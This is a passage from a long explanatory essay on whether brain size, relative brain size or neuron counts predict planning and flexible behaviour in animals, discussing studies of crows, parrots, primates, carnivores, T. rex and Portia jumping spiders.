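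Even that conclusion seems doubtful for this task. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested 38 parrots of four species, whose brains are at least as large as those of crows. Average success rates ranged from 33% to 59% across the species. The low scores were partly due to the scoring, which counted any touch of the tube as a failure. When the team counted only touches aimed at the food as failures, the best species, the great green macaw, rose from 59% to 77%, but African grey parrots barely improved. The parrots also got better over the ten trials, so some may have been learning how transparent walls work. Parrots are good at waiting for a better reward, so it would be odd to conclude that they lack self-control.

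*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (Audet, Couture and colleagues, 2024) then tested 203 birds of 15 species on a version of the cylinder task. Performance was not significantly related to absolute or relative brain size. All 15 species were passerines, the large order that includes crows, finches and sparrows, so the result may not apply to birds in general. But it does suggest that three crow species that performed very well strongly influenced the earlier correlation.

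The cylinder task is also a poor test of planning. The correct response is to go to the end of the tube, which the animal has just practised with an opaque tube, so an animal acting purely on habit could score 100% if the sight of the food did not distract it. The A-not-B task instead requires the animal to abandon a habit, but the animal has just watched the food move and does not need to imagine future events.

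The two tasks may not measure the same thing. In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed results from five inhibition tasks that another team had given to the same primate species. The scores fell into two clusters. One contained A-not-B and a task in which the animal waits for a larger reward, and the other contained reaching around a transparent screen and two other tasks where the food is in view. The cylinder task was not among the five, but it closely resembles the screen task. Waiting for a larger reward is closer to planning because the animal gives up something for a future benefit, although Lind's program does this too.

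### New tricks in the wild

Some of the best-known evidence for relative brain size also comes from the behaviour of wild birds. In 1921 people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream. Lefebvre's team has collected more than 2,300 reports of birds doing something new like this, mostly to get food. They count the reports for each group of birds and correct for how much researchers have studied it, since a well-studied bird has more chances to be seen doing something unusual. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews the results. Ravens and crows have by far the highest corrected rate, more than eight standard deviations above the average for birds.

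Bird groups with larger brains for their body size have higher innovation rates, but absolute brain size does not predict these rates. Lefebvre attributes this to ostriches, emus, bustards and turkeys, which have very large bodies and poor cognitive skills. An ostrich, for example, has a larger brain than a crow but no long record of innovations. In primates, however, innovation correlates with both the absolute and the relative size of the cortex.

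These correlations are highly significant but weak. Across bird families, relative brain size explains 13.4% of the variation in the diversity of technical innovations, a correlation of about 0.37. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the family with the relatively larger brain would be the more inventive in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Lea and colleagues note that some researchers use relative brain size as a proxy for flexibility because the correlation is so reliable. Studies do find it repeatedly, but it is too weak to be a good guide to a particular species.

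The reports seem to measure a real ability. Besides the cylinder task, Audet and colleagues gave their 15 species four puzzles, in which a bird had to pull, flip, pierce or drag an obstacle to reach food. Species that had invented more new feeding techniques in the wild solved the puzzles in fewer trials, but species that had been seen eating more new types of food did not. Better puzzle-solvers also had larger brains, both in absolute terms and for their body size.

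The birds that were good at puzzles were not especially good at learning which colour meant food, or at relearning after the experimenters switched the colours. Brain size did not predict success on those colour tasks. This makes it less likely that large-brained birds solve puzzles because they learn associations faster. Shyer birds did worse on the puzzles, but the link with brain size remained after the team allowed for this. These results do not show that large-brained birds plan, because a bird can also solve a puzzle if it keeps trying different movements. The first blue tit to open a milk bottle, for example, may have been pecking at the lid as it would peck at bark, and found the cream by accident.

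### Carnivores and puzzle boxes

The main experimental evidence that relative brain size matters in mammals comes from a study of zoo carnivores. Benson-Amram's team gave 140 animals from 39 species a steel mesh box with food inside, scaled to the animal's size, and 49 of them opened it. Species with larger brains for their body mass succeeded significantly more often (p = 0.013). When the team left body mass out of the analysis, species with larger brains still tended to succeed more often, but the result was not significant (p = 0.14). Neither living in large groups nor having dexterous paws significantly predicted success. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites the study in support of the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability, but calls that idea "highly controversial".

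Relative brain size was only loosely linked to success across families. Bears and members of the dog family had almost the same average brain size for their bodies, but 9 of 13 bears opened the box, compared with only 6 of 25 from the dog family. Animals from the weasel family had average-sized brains for their bodies, and 8 of 17 succeeded. In an analysis of only each animal's first three trials, the link with relative brain size narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

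The box was new to the animals, so none could already have had a habit for opening it. In this respect, the task is closer to flexible planning than the cylinder task. But an animal could scratch, bite and pull until the latch gave way, and then repeat whatever had worked. The successful animals got faster over repeated trials, so they learned something about the box, but they may not have worked out the solution before their first success. Experimenters could test this by letting an animal inspect the latch without touching it and then seeing whether its first movement was the right one.

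### Why different measures win

Absolute and relative brain size can both be calculated by dividing brain mass by body mass raised to some power. The power is zero for absolute size, so body mass has no effect, and two thirds for EQ, a measure of relative size. A study that compares only these two leaves out the exponents in between, including 0.27, which fits primates' test results better than EQ does.

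Whether absolute or body-corrected brain size predicts better depends partly on which large-bodied animals are in the sample. In primates, the great apes have the biggest bodies and do best on the tests, so a strong correction for body size ranks the best performers lower. In birds, the correction helps because it ranks ostriches and turkeys lower. The ten birds in the cylinder analysis included none that large, which helps explain why absolute size did well there but failed to predict innovation across birds as a whole. The pattern in carnivores is more mixed. Bears are large and did well with the puzzle box, but most of the cats, which include some of the largest carnivores, failed.

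Correcting for body size can also leave very little variation to study. If body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in primate brain size, less than 10% remains for comparing relative brain size. An error in a species' typical body mass, which can differ greatly between males and females, would therefore affect these comparisons much more than comparisons of absolute brain size.

Brains also differ in how they are built. Willemet found that monkeys and apes have about twice as much neocortex as carnivores with the same size medulla, the part at the base of the brain that handles functions such as breathing. Birds pack far more neurons into each gram of brain than mammals do. A gram of brain is therefore not equivalent across groups, and changing the exponent doesn't fix that. With body masses of 1.2 kg for a raven and 50 kg for a chimpanzee, Jerison's mammal formula reduces the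 chimpanzee's 25-fold advantage in brain size, but still leaves it about twofold.

Absolute brain size predicts test performance better than relative brain size among primates, the subjects of most research on which conditions favoured intelligence. Yet these studies usually try to explain relative size, assuming that the excess over what the body needs makes an animal intelligent. The great apes are at the top of Deaner's ranking, but gorillas eat a lot of leaves and have small brains for their bodies, so in studies of relative size they look like evidence that a leafy diet goes with low intelligence.

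## Do neuron counts predict flexible behaviour better than brain size?

A goldcrest, a short-tailed shrew and a painted turtle each have a brain of about 0.37 grams. The turtle's contains 14.3 million neurons, the shrew's 58.8 million and the goldcrest's 164 million (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2024, *How smart was T. rex?*). If neurons do most of a brain's computing, brain weight is a poor way to compare such different animals. Neuron counts might also explain why jackdaws do about as well as gorillas on the transparent-tube task.

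### Counting neurons

The traditional way to count neurons is to examine thin slices of brain under a microscope and extrapolate to the whole. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced another method, the isotropic fractionator, which first turns the tissue into an even suspension. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) describe cutting out a region of the brain and grinding it in a detergent solution until only the cells' nuclei remain intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, count them in at least four samples of a hundredth of a millilitre each, and scale up to the full volume.

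The suspension also contains nuclei from cells that are not neurons. To find the proportion of neurons, Ströckens and colleagues add an antibody that sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, then check 500 nuclei for it. Birds' red blood cells have nuclei too, unlike those of mammals, but they are oval and easy to leave out. The estimate is then:

neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of suspension × proportion of nuclei that belong to neurons

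One half of a carrion crow's forebrain has about 600 million cells, of which about 410 million (68%) are neurons. Grinding up the tissue to count the cells gives a reliable total but leaves no record of how the neurons were connected.

### Macaws and monkeys

Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and others used the method on 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) reports that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

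Birds fit many neurons into a small brain by keeping most of them small and connected to near neighbours, with only a few large enough to reach distant parts of the brain. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain twice the size has fewer than twice as many neurons. Primates, parrots and songbirds don't follow this pattern.

The location of the neurons also matters. Most researchers expect planning to depend on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. Two animals with the same total number of neurons can have very different numbers there. Mammals have only about one neuron in the pallium for every four in the cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Parrots have 1.6 in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, according to *Parrots have evolved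 a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*.

Herculano-Houzel argues that the absolute number of pallial neurons determines an animal's cognitive capacity, whatever the size of its brain or body. She reasons that neurons are the units that process information, so an animal with more of them in the pallium can do more complex processing. This would explain why birds with tiny brains do well on tests designed for apes. If she is right, species with similar pallial counts should also have similar abilities even if one brain is many times heavier, which brain size would not predict. In 2016 she acknowledged that nobody had firmly established the link between neuron count and intelligence.

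AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the future of AI, tried to test the link with a survey in its *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*. It chose two animals with just over 3 billion neurons in the whole brain, the blue-and-yellow macaw and the squirrel monkey, and two with about half as many, the grey parrot and the owl monkey. It then gave 83 people anonymised descriptions of how each animal behaves in the wild. Respondents judged the pair with more neurons to be more intelligent overall, and did not favour either birds or primates.

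This result is what we would expect if Herculano-Houzel is right, but it is weak evidence. It depended on tool use, which only the animals with more neurons showed. Descriptions of wild behaviour also leave out what animals can learn from people. Alex, the best-known talking parrot in science, could name an object's colour, but he was a grey parrot and so belonged to the group that came out as less intelligent.

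### Inventive birds

There is little direct evidence on whether neuron counts predict behaviour. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, know of only one study that uses measured counts and accounts for kinship between species. Kinship matters because crows, ravens and jackdaws may have inherited both their many neurons and their inventiveness from the same ancestor, in which case they are closer to one independent data point than to three. Herculano-Houzel had earlier found that scores on the transparent-tube task rose with pallial neuron number across birds and primates, but she did not account for kinship.

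Daniel Sol's team published the study in 2022. It covers 111 bird species from 24 families. The team compared neuron counts with more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique, drawn from 204 ornithology journals published between 1960 and 2020. They left out owls because people rarely see what owls do at night, leaving 99 species. They controlled for research effort, how widely each species ranged and whether it lived in towns.

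Bird species with more neurons innovated more, particularly in their feeding techniques, even after accounting for body mass. Neuron counts in the pallium, and to a lesser extent the cerebellum, predicted innovation better than counts in the brainstem, which has less to do with cognition. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because density tends to fall as birds' brains get bigger and gain neurons.

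These results offer a way to reconcile absolute and relative brain size. The pallium takes up much of a bird's brain, so a species that evolves many more pallial neurons ends up with a bigger brain, both in absolute terms and for its body size. Larger species of parrots and songbirds have disproportionately many pallial neurons, while larger species in groups such as ducks and hawks gain fewer. A bird can therefore have a big brain because it has a big body, without having many extra pallial neurons. The greater adjutant, a stork weighing over 7 kg, has the heaviest brain of the 1,976 species in the team's brain-size data, but ranks about 300th after correction for body size.

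This may be why correcting for body size improves predictions of innovation in birds. Ostriches and turkeys, which rank lower after the correction, have large brains that are not especially rich in pallial neurons. Sol's team suggest that parrots and songbirds have so many of these neurons because they hatch helpless and develop for a long time in the nest, which gives the late-growing pallium more time to add them.

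The study is less informative about whether counting neurons is worth the effort. Absolute and relative brain size together accounted for about 80% of the variation in pallial neuron number, so a bird's brain mass and body mass already give a good estimate of its count. The study mainly compared neurons in different parts of the brain. Showing that neuron counts predict innovation better than brain size would have required comparing the two directly.

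### Ravens, chimpanzees and ostriches

Onur Güntürkün, a neuroscientist who studies how birds think, is more sceptical about total counts. In *Why birds are smart*, he, Pusch and Rose argue that crows and parrots match great apes across a wide range of cognitive tests. Yet a raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion, compared with 7.4 billion in a chimpanzee. The gap is smaller in neurons than in brain size, since a chimpanzee's braincase is about 25 times as large as a raven's, while its pallium has only six times as many neurons. But if the birds do match apes in cognition, that sixfold difference still needs explaining.

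They may not be equals. Güntürkün and colleagues count the raven experiments as evidence of planning, but Lind's program largely reproduced those results. The sixfold gap is a problem for Herculano-Houzel's theory only to the extent that the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

In an earlier comparison of apes, corvids and pigeons across five areas of cognition, Güntürkün and others concluded that neuron number was a poor predictor of what a species could eventually do. Pigeons have far fewer pallial neurons than crows, but with enough training they can master complex tasks, such as telling four-letter English words from misspelt ones. They need many more trials, though, and more examples to learn an abstract rule, and they struggle to apply what they have learned to new material. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes the comparison's conclusion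 that a "neuronal surplus" may bring "faster and more flexible learning".

If that is right, neuron counts could predict scores on many tests of flexibility without predicting planning, because a fast associative learner will often do well on those tests. However, the larger-brained songbirds in Audet and colleagues' study were no better at the colour tasks, which does not fit this explanation.

Ströckens and colleagues proposed that only some pallial neurons matter. Some parts of the pallium mainly receive information from the senses or control movement. Associative areas lie between these and combine information, which seems closer to what planning requires. In birds the main associative areas are the mesopallium and the nidopallium. Ströckens and colleagues counted the neurons in these areas in three crow species and three other birds, including the ostrich, which has the largest brain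 of any living bird but is not known for being clever. The table gives average counts for one half of the brain, based on four birds of each species, and combines the two associative areas.

| | Forebrain mass | Pallial neurons | Associative neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.4 g | 40 million | 31 million |
| Chicken | 0.5 g | 62 million | 46 million |
| Ostrich | 8.2 g | 208 million | 124 million |
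| Hooded crow | 2.7 g | 302 million | 238 million |
| Carrion crow | 2.5 g | 336 million | 272 million |
| Rook | 2.4 g | 409 million | 330 million |

The ostrich is a good argument against using brain mass, because its forebrain is about three times as heavy as a crow's but has fewer neurons. It is a weaker argument for counting only associative neurons, because both counts put the birds in much the same order. On average, the crows had 1.5 to 2 times as many pallial neurons as the ostrich and 1.9 to 2.7 times as many associative ones. Ströckens and colleagues stress that the crows had about twice as many associative neurons as the ostrich, while only the rook had significantly more pallial neurons overall. But with four birds per species, a difference can easily miss statistical significance.

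Associative areas hold about 80% of a crow's pallial neurons, 78% of a pigeon's and 74% of a chicken's. Only the ostrich has a much lower share, at 60%. The case for counting associative neurons rather than all pallial neurons therefore relies heavily on the ostrich.

Güntürkün and colleagues also point out that crows have roughly as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex, an associative area at the front of the brain. They admit that this comparison is "not entirely fair", because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too. Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing which neurons to count, and if total neurons don't put crows level with apes, some smaller set probably will. Such a match is weak support for a theory unless someone chose the set beforehand. Güntürkün and colleagues also base their argument on three other features that clever birds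 and mammals share, including an area that works like the prefrontal cortex and a rich supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to the associative areas.

### How many neurons did Tyrannosaurus have?

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied her theory to dinosaurs. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had 3.3 billion neurons in its forebrain, about as many as a baboon, and suggested that it might have used tools and had a culture. To make the estimate, she first calculated a brain mass of 343 grams by assuming that the brain filled the space inside the skull. *Tyrannosaurus* and its relatives seemed to have brains about as large for their bodies as birds do, so she then assumed that their neurons were packed as in certain living birds.

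*How smart was T. rex?*, by Caspar and colleagues, disputed nearly every step of Herculano-Houzel's estimate. In crocodiles and alligators, the brain fills only part of the braincase, and most dinosaur skulls suggest a similar arrangement. Assuming that the brain filled 31% or 42% of the space, Caspar and colleagues calculated brain masses between 97 and 174 grams for three adult skulls. They also saw no good reason to assume that neurons were packed as densely as in birds, and objected that Herculano-Houzel had included young dinosaurs and ignored kinship between species. Their revised count was closer to 360 million neurons, about a ninth of the original figure, according to Science News Explores' *Just how brainy was a T. rex?* The smaller brain mass lowers the count by a factor of 2 to 3.5, so much of the difference comes from assumptions about the forebrain's share of the brain and the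 density of its neurons.

Caspar and colleagues also argued that even a correct neuron count would predict behaviour poorly. In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) agreed that nobody could reliably estimate neuron counts for dinosaurs, but defended using counts for living animals. They called forebrain neuron number the best available brain measure for predicting cognition in birds and mammals. Their team included Mathias Osvath, one of the two researchers who ran the raven experiments.

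Jensen and colleagues also drew on a hypothesis by Osvath and others about why birds and mammals have so many neurons. Warm-blooded animals need a lot of food. According to the hypothesis, this favoured animals that could explore efficiently by simulating where their actions would lead, and bigger, denser brains evolved to support the simulations. Few other proposals link a particular selection pressure to planning as well as to brain size.

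In their December 2025 reply, Caspar and colleagues accept the logic of this hypothesis but argue that the fossils don't support it. Several extinct groups that were probably warm-blooded kept small, simple brains, and some relatives of *Tyrannosaurus* kept theirs for about 150 million years. If a high demand for food were enough to produce larger brains, more of these groups should have evolved them. However, the fossils can't show whether the animals ran simulations, and it isn't certain which of them were warm-blooded.

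For living animals, the two sides disagree mainly about the strength of the evidence. Jensen and colleagues cite 16 articles to support the claim that forebrain neuron counts are associated with cognition. The reply objects that none of the 16 considers neuron counts directly and that most emphasise relative brain size. Caspar and colleagues do not deny that neuron counts are related to cognition, but they think the relationship is too noisy to predict what a species can do.

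If extra neurons improve cognition, individuals with more of them should also do better than others of their species. Guppies bred for larger brains support this idea, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. In humans, indirect measures of neuron number provide some evidence of a moderate effect, but it differs markedly between men and women. These results are hard to weigh against comparisons between species. Two ordinary mice differ much less in neuron number than a pigeon and a crow do, so a real effect in mice could be too small to detect. Selective breeding, however, exaggerates the differences between guppies.

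In 2024, Caspar and colleagues argued that whales have more neurons in the cortex than humans without being cleverer, which would be a serious problem for Herculano-Houzel's case for neuron counts. They have since withdrawn that argument. A new count in a minke whale, which Herculano-Houzel helped to carry out, suggests that earlier studies greatly overestimated the number of neurons in whales. If so, whales support neuron counts over absolute brain size, which wrongly ranks them above humans because their brains are heavier.

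### Neurons and body mass

Neuron counts would be especially useful if they did not have to be corrected for body size, as Herculano-Houzel believes. She regards body mass as a poor guide to the number of forebrain neurons. She is right about distantly related groups, since a songbird has far more neurons than a lizard of the same weight.

Within groups, by contrast, larger animals tend to have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains about 60% of the variation in forebrain neuron number across birds and 78 to 82% across mammals. The figure is higher among more closely related species, about 88% for parrots and songbirds and 90% for primates. Even humans and ravens have roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate and a songbird of their size. Neuron counts in primates are therefore almost as closely tied to body mass as brain size is.

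Caspar and colleagues take this as a sign that bigger bodies need more forebrain neurons, perhaps to process sensations and control movement. They also cite the southern elephant seal. Males are much larger than females and their brains weigh 1,431 grams on average, compared with 899 grams for females, but nobody has suggested that males are correspondingly more intelligent.

Sol's team offer another explanation for at least part of the pattern. Large animals tend to live longer, so they have more time to benefit from what they learn, and evolution may favour intelligence more strongly in them. On this view, some of a large species' extra neurons are used for thinking, and correcting for body size would remove part of what researchers want to measure. The correlation is compatible with both explanations, and researchers would need to know what the extra neurons do to tell them apart.

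### Where brain mass and neuron counts disagree

Neuron counts are clearly better than brain mass for comparing distantly related groups. They help explain why an ostrich is not cleverer than a crow, and why a crow can compete with animals whose brains are many times heavier. Among close relatives they add much less information, because species with larger brains usually have more neurons. Most studies of which conditions favoured intelligence compare primates with other primates, so switching from brain mass to neuron counts would probably change few of the rankings.

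None of the evidence so far links neuron counts to planning specifically. The strongest result concerns feeding innovations, and the comparison of apes, corvids and pigeons suggests that extra neurons may mainly speed up learning. A direct test would best use animals for which the two measures predict different results. A rook and a marmoset, for example, have brains of the same weight, but the rook has three times as many pallial neurons. If planning ability depends on the number of pallial neurons, rooks should do better than marmosets on tests that separate planning from association, such as the one Redshaw proposed for ravens. Rooks and marmosets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone would prove little, but brain mass could not easily explain the same outcome across several such pairs.

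## How much planning can a very small brain do?

Insects and spiders usually have about a million neurons or fewer, and they have no pallium. Yet some jumping spiders a few millimetres long seem to choose a route before they set off, without any training. If they do, planning does not require hundreds of millions of pallial neurons.

### Neurons in a pinhead

Estimates of the fruit fly's neuron count vary. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) used the grind-and-count method and found 199,380 neurons in the fly brain. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a round figure of 100,000, and a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, reported by Live Science, contains 166,000. A worker honeybee's brain is roughly one cubic millimetre and has about 810,000 neurons, more than half of which process vision. The smallest insects fly, mate and find hosts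 with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer.

Nobody had counted a jumping spider's neurons when Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) reviewed jumping spiders' abilities in *Arthropod Intelligence?* They note that estimates even for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands. According to *A spider in motion*, a honeybee's brain has almost ten times as many neurons as that of *Cupiennius*, a large wandering spider, which would give *Cupiennius* a little over 80,000. A jumping spider might have more for its size, since *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* ranks jumping spiders and wolf spiders highest among arachnids for the part of the brain that handles learning and memory.

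Brain size is a poor substitute for these missing counts. Barrett and Godfrey's *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* (2026) reports that in the desert bee *Centris pallida*, females' brains were 12% heavier than males' but had 62% more cells. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* describes a more extreme case, an orb-weaving spider whose young have brains only 4% as large as an adult's but may have a similar number of neurons, because their neurons are much smaller.

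### Spiders that look before they walk

The best evidence of planning in such small brains comes from *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunts other spiders, often in their own webs. The prey can fight back, so *Portia* often takes a detour to reach a good position for an attack. Its eyesight is sharp enough that experimenters can show it a whole problem from a distance.

In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) put each spider on a platform 25 cm high, from which it could see its prey, a dangling dead spider. Two raised tracks began at poles near the platform, and only one led to the prey. After climbing down, the spider could not see the prey again until it was well along the correct track. The study used 12 arrangements and 624 spiders, all raised in the laboratory and new to the problem. In some arrangements the spider had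 to start by walking away from the prey, or pass the wrong pole to reach the right one. Many spiders touched neither pole, but most of those that made a choice chose correctly. The effect was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of arrangements.

Later experimenters stood the apparatus in water, which *Portia* avoids. In one version, described by Cross and colleagues, the spider looked from a tower at dead prey in one box and pieces of leaf in another, each at the end of its own walkway. The experimenters emptied both boxes once the spider had climbed down. 251 spiders took the walkway that had led to the prey, and 15 took the other. Each spider had a single trial, so this was not trial and error. *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) reports that all 15 species tested chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one.

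A spider that can choose between two detours may still not recognise when it needs one. To find out, Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, gave young *Portia africana* a single winding walkway and, in some trials, a causeway straight to the prey. A wall hid the prey once the spider left the tower. The spider could also leave the apparatus by climbing a wall at the back. The spiders chose as follows:

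| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Edge facing the box | Walkway | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Most spiders that had seen prey took the direct path if there was one, and the detour if there wasn't. None took the detour after seeing only leaves, so those that took it after seeing prey were probably not just exploring. But 22 of the spiders that had seen prey went to the edge facing it when only water lay ahead. The spiders were also better at choosing the detour than at finishing it. Only 12 of the 38 that chose the detour when it was the only route got to the end within 45 minutes without turning back, compared with 41 of the 49 that chose the direct path.

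### How much does the spider have to represent?

Unlike the transparent tube, these experiments are not mainly tests of self-control. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) says that tasks where the goal disappears from view after the start are better suited to studying memory and route planning. The spider experiments also largely avoid Lind's objection about the ravens, since the spiders had no rewarded practice with the apparatus.

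There are simpler explanations, though. *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* (Hill, 1979) found that jumping spiders approach prey by heading for a visible part of a plant that might lead to it, while remembering where the prey is. They can choose these targets one at a time. Tarsitano and Jackson doubted that this was enough for *Portia*, which could pick the correct pole even when that pole was on the far side of the platform from the prey. They also looked for a simple rule that would predict which arrangements the spiders would attempt, and found none. That is only weak evidence against simple rules, because they may not have thought of the right one.

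The rule might be to find the prey, follow the track back by eye to the ground, and then walk to the last place looked at. A spider using this rule would choose the correct pole even if it first had to move away from the prey, and it would only have to remember one place. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes an account of another experiment in which *Portia* "plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route", which sounds rather like this rule.

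Tarsitano and Jackson found that almost half of the spiders that climbed the wrong pole gave up at the top, although the prey was not visible from the top of either pole. This suggests that the spiders remember more than the starting point. They may have remembered the shape of the route or, as Hill's account would suggest, noticed that the track did not fit the remembered direction of the prey.

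Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, write that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance". Cross and Jackson reject the idea that extended cognition, in which an animal relies on its surroundings for part of the work, removes the need for an internal representation here. But a spider on a tower can see the whole route, so it may solve most of the problem by looking. If it chooses a pole because it has seen where the track leads, that seems like planning in a minimal sense, though it is much less demanding than imagining a route that is out of sight.

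It may not be flexible planning either. Cross and colleagues call the ability innate, and *Portia* takes detours to prey in the wild, so it may have evolved a ready response even though each route is new. They also describe a less familiar problem, in which a spider had to escape from an island by leaping or swimming. The experimenters chose at random which method would work, and used a small scoop to make waves that pushed the spider forwards or back. *Portia* tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch after a failure, which is flexible but is trial and error rather than planning. *Portia* has therefore shown signs of planning on a familiar kind of problem and flexibility on an unfamiliar one, but not yet both on the same problem.

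### Bees with balls and puzzle boxes

Honeybees probably have several times as many neurons as *Portia*, but the evidence that bees plan is weaker. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and others caught honeybees, released them in unexpected places and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the course that would have been right if nobody had moved them. They then searched before flying straight to the hive, sometimes by way of a feeder. Menzel and others inferred that bees have a map-like memory, which would let them work out new shortcuts. Critics reply that a bee could compare the skyline with views it remembers from earlier flights and head in the direction that improves the match.

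Bumblebees can also learn tasks that resemble tool use. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained some bees to move a ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water, then let untrained bees watch. The trained bee always moved the farthest of three balls, because the other two were stuck down. When all three could move, the observers usually chose the nearest, so they did not simply copy the trained bee. However, they may only have learned that a ball in the centre goes with sugar, and then pushed the first ball they came to.

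A two-step puzzle box seems a better test of looking ahead. In a 2024 study by Alice Bridges and others, bumblebees had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to reach sugar. Bees without a demonstrator failed to open the box with up to 24 days of access. Five of 15 bees learned to open it from a trained bee, without ever being rewarded for the first step alone. This is impressive social learning, but it does not suggest much foresight. The experimenters could not train the demonstrators to move the blue tab without temporarily rewarding that step. A bee that understood how moving the blue tab would free the red one should not have needed the extra reward. The observers may have been drawn to where the demonstrator was working, and then learned the sequence by association.

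### What small circuits can do

Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that many abilities people associate with large brains need very few neurons. They cited models of small circuits that can perform tasks such as distinguishing numbers or sorting things into categories. In their view, bigger brains often contain more copies of similar circuits, which add finer perception, more memory and more parallel processing. They doubted that these additions usually produce new kinds of behaviour, and thought the connections between circuits might matter more.

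Some later evidence fits this. *Evolution of neural circuitry and cognition* (Farnworth and Montgomery, 2024) describes genetic experiments in which fruit flies with extra cells in the mushroom bodies, a centre for learning and memory, could represent smells in finer detail. It also discusses a group of tropical butterflies that return to the same places for pollen over a long adult life. Their mushroom bodies evolved to contain about eight times as many neurons, with much the same layout, and the paper links this expansion to a greater reliance on long-term memory.

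None of this shows that a small circuit can plan, because sorting objects into categories doesn't require an animal to represent the future. A model built for one task also leaves out everything else a brain has to do, so it may greatly underestimate how many neurons an animal needs.

Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, make a related case that human cognition grew out of basic operations that insects share. They propose four:

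- **Deliberation:** Fruit flies take longer to tell two concentrations of a smell apart when the concentrations are similar.
- **Active sampling:** A fly following a smell through turbulent air pauses and turns to gather more information.
- **Learning without immediate reward:** Insects can transfer the value of one smell to another.
- **Generalisation:** Bees can learn rules such as "same" or "different" and apply them to new images.

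These may well be ingredients of planning, but an animal could have all four without being able to plan. Waddell and Park measure deliberation by the delay before an animal responds, and a fly can spend that time working out what it is smelling now. Lind's program also passes value from one cue to another, without ever looking ahead. Active sampling comes closest to planning, because Waddell and Park take it as a sign that the insect has an internal model of the world. But a fly could keep track of where a smell was without predicting what would happen if it turned left.

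### What a neuron count leaves out

A neuron count contains no information about how the neurons are connected. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports on the order of 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses in a fruit fly's brain, or about a thousand synapses per neuron. Rearranging those connections could change what the brain does without changing the neuron count.

Even a complete wiring diagram would not fully show how a brain works, because the same connection can have different effects in different species. Farnworth and Montgomery discuss two fruit fly species, *Drosophila melanogaster* and *Drosophila simulans*, with similar numbers of cells in their courtship circuits. The two species' brains respond differently to the same courtship scent because a signal that excites part of the circuit in one species inhibits it in the other. Brain size and neuron counts would not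 reveal this difference.

Barton and Barrett think the search for a single measure is misguided, since brains evolved to control particular bodies in particular surroundings (*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, 2025). They compare it to arguing over whether engine size or the number of cylinders better explains how an engine works. Either might predict acceleration, but neither would explain the difference between a car engine and an aircraft engine. They also cite experiments on the A-not-B task in which babies who had failed could pass after someone put weights on their arms or stood them up. Their brains had not grown between attempts, so the score depended partly on their bodies.

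*Portia*, for example, could not inspect a distant track from a tower if it had poor eyesight, however many neurons it had. Barton and Barrett go further and question whether researchers can ever establish that an animal uses internal representations, because other explanations always seem possible. That is a fair worry about behavioural tests, but it is less convincing when researchers can also study the brain directly, as they have with the place cells of rats.

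### The smallest planner and the longest plan

Insects and spiders are most useful for finding out how small a brain can be and still plan. One convincing case would set an upper limit on the minimum number of neurons needed. If *Portia* plans its detours and its brain has about 100,000 neurons, then at least one kind of planning is possible with about 1/12,000 as many neurons as a raven has in its pallium. A small brain would then be poor evidence that an animal cannot plan. The minimum could be lower still, and some small artificial networks also appear to plan.

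Failures are much less informative than successes. A fly that ignores a detour may not see the prey or may not care about it, and a differently wired brain of the same size might do better.

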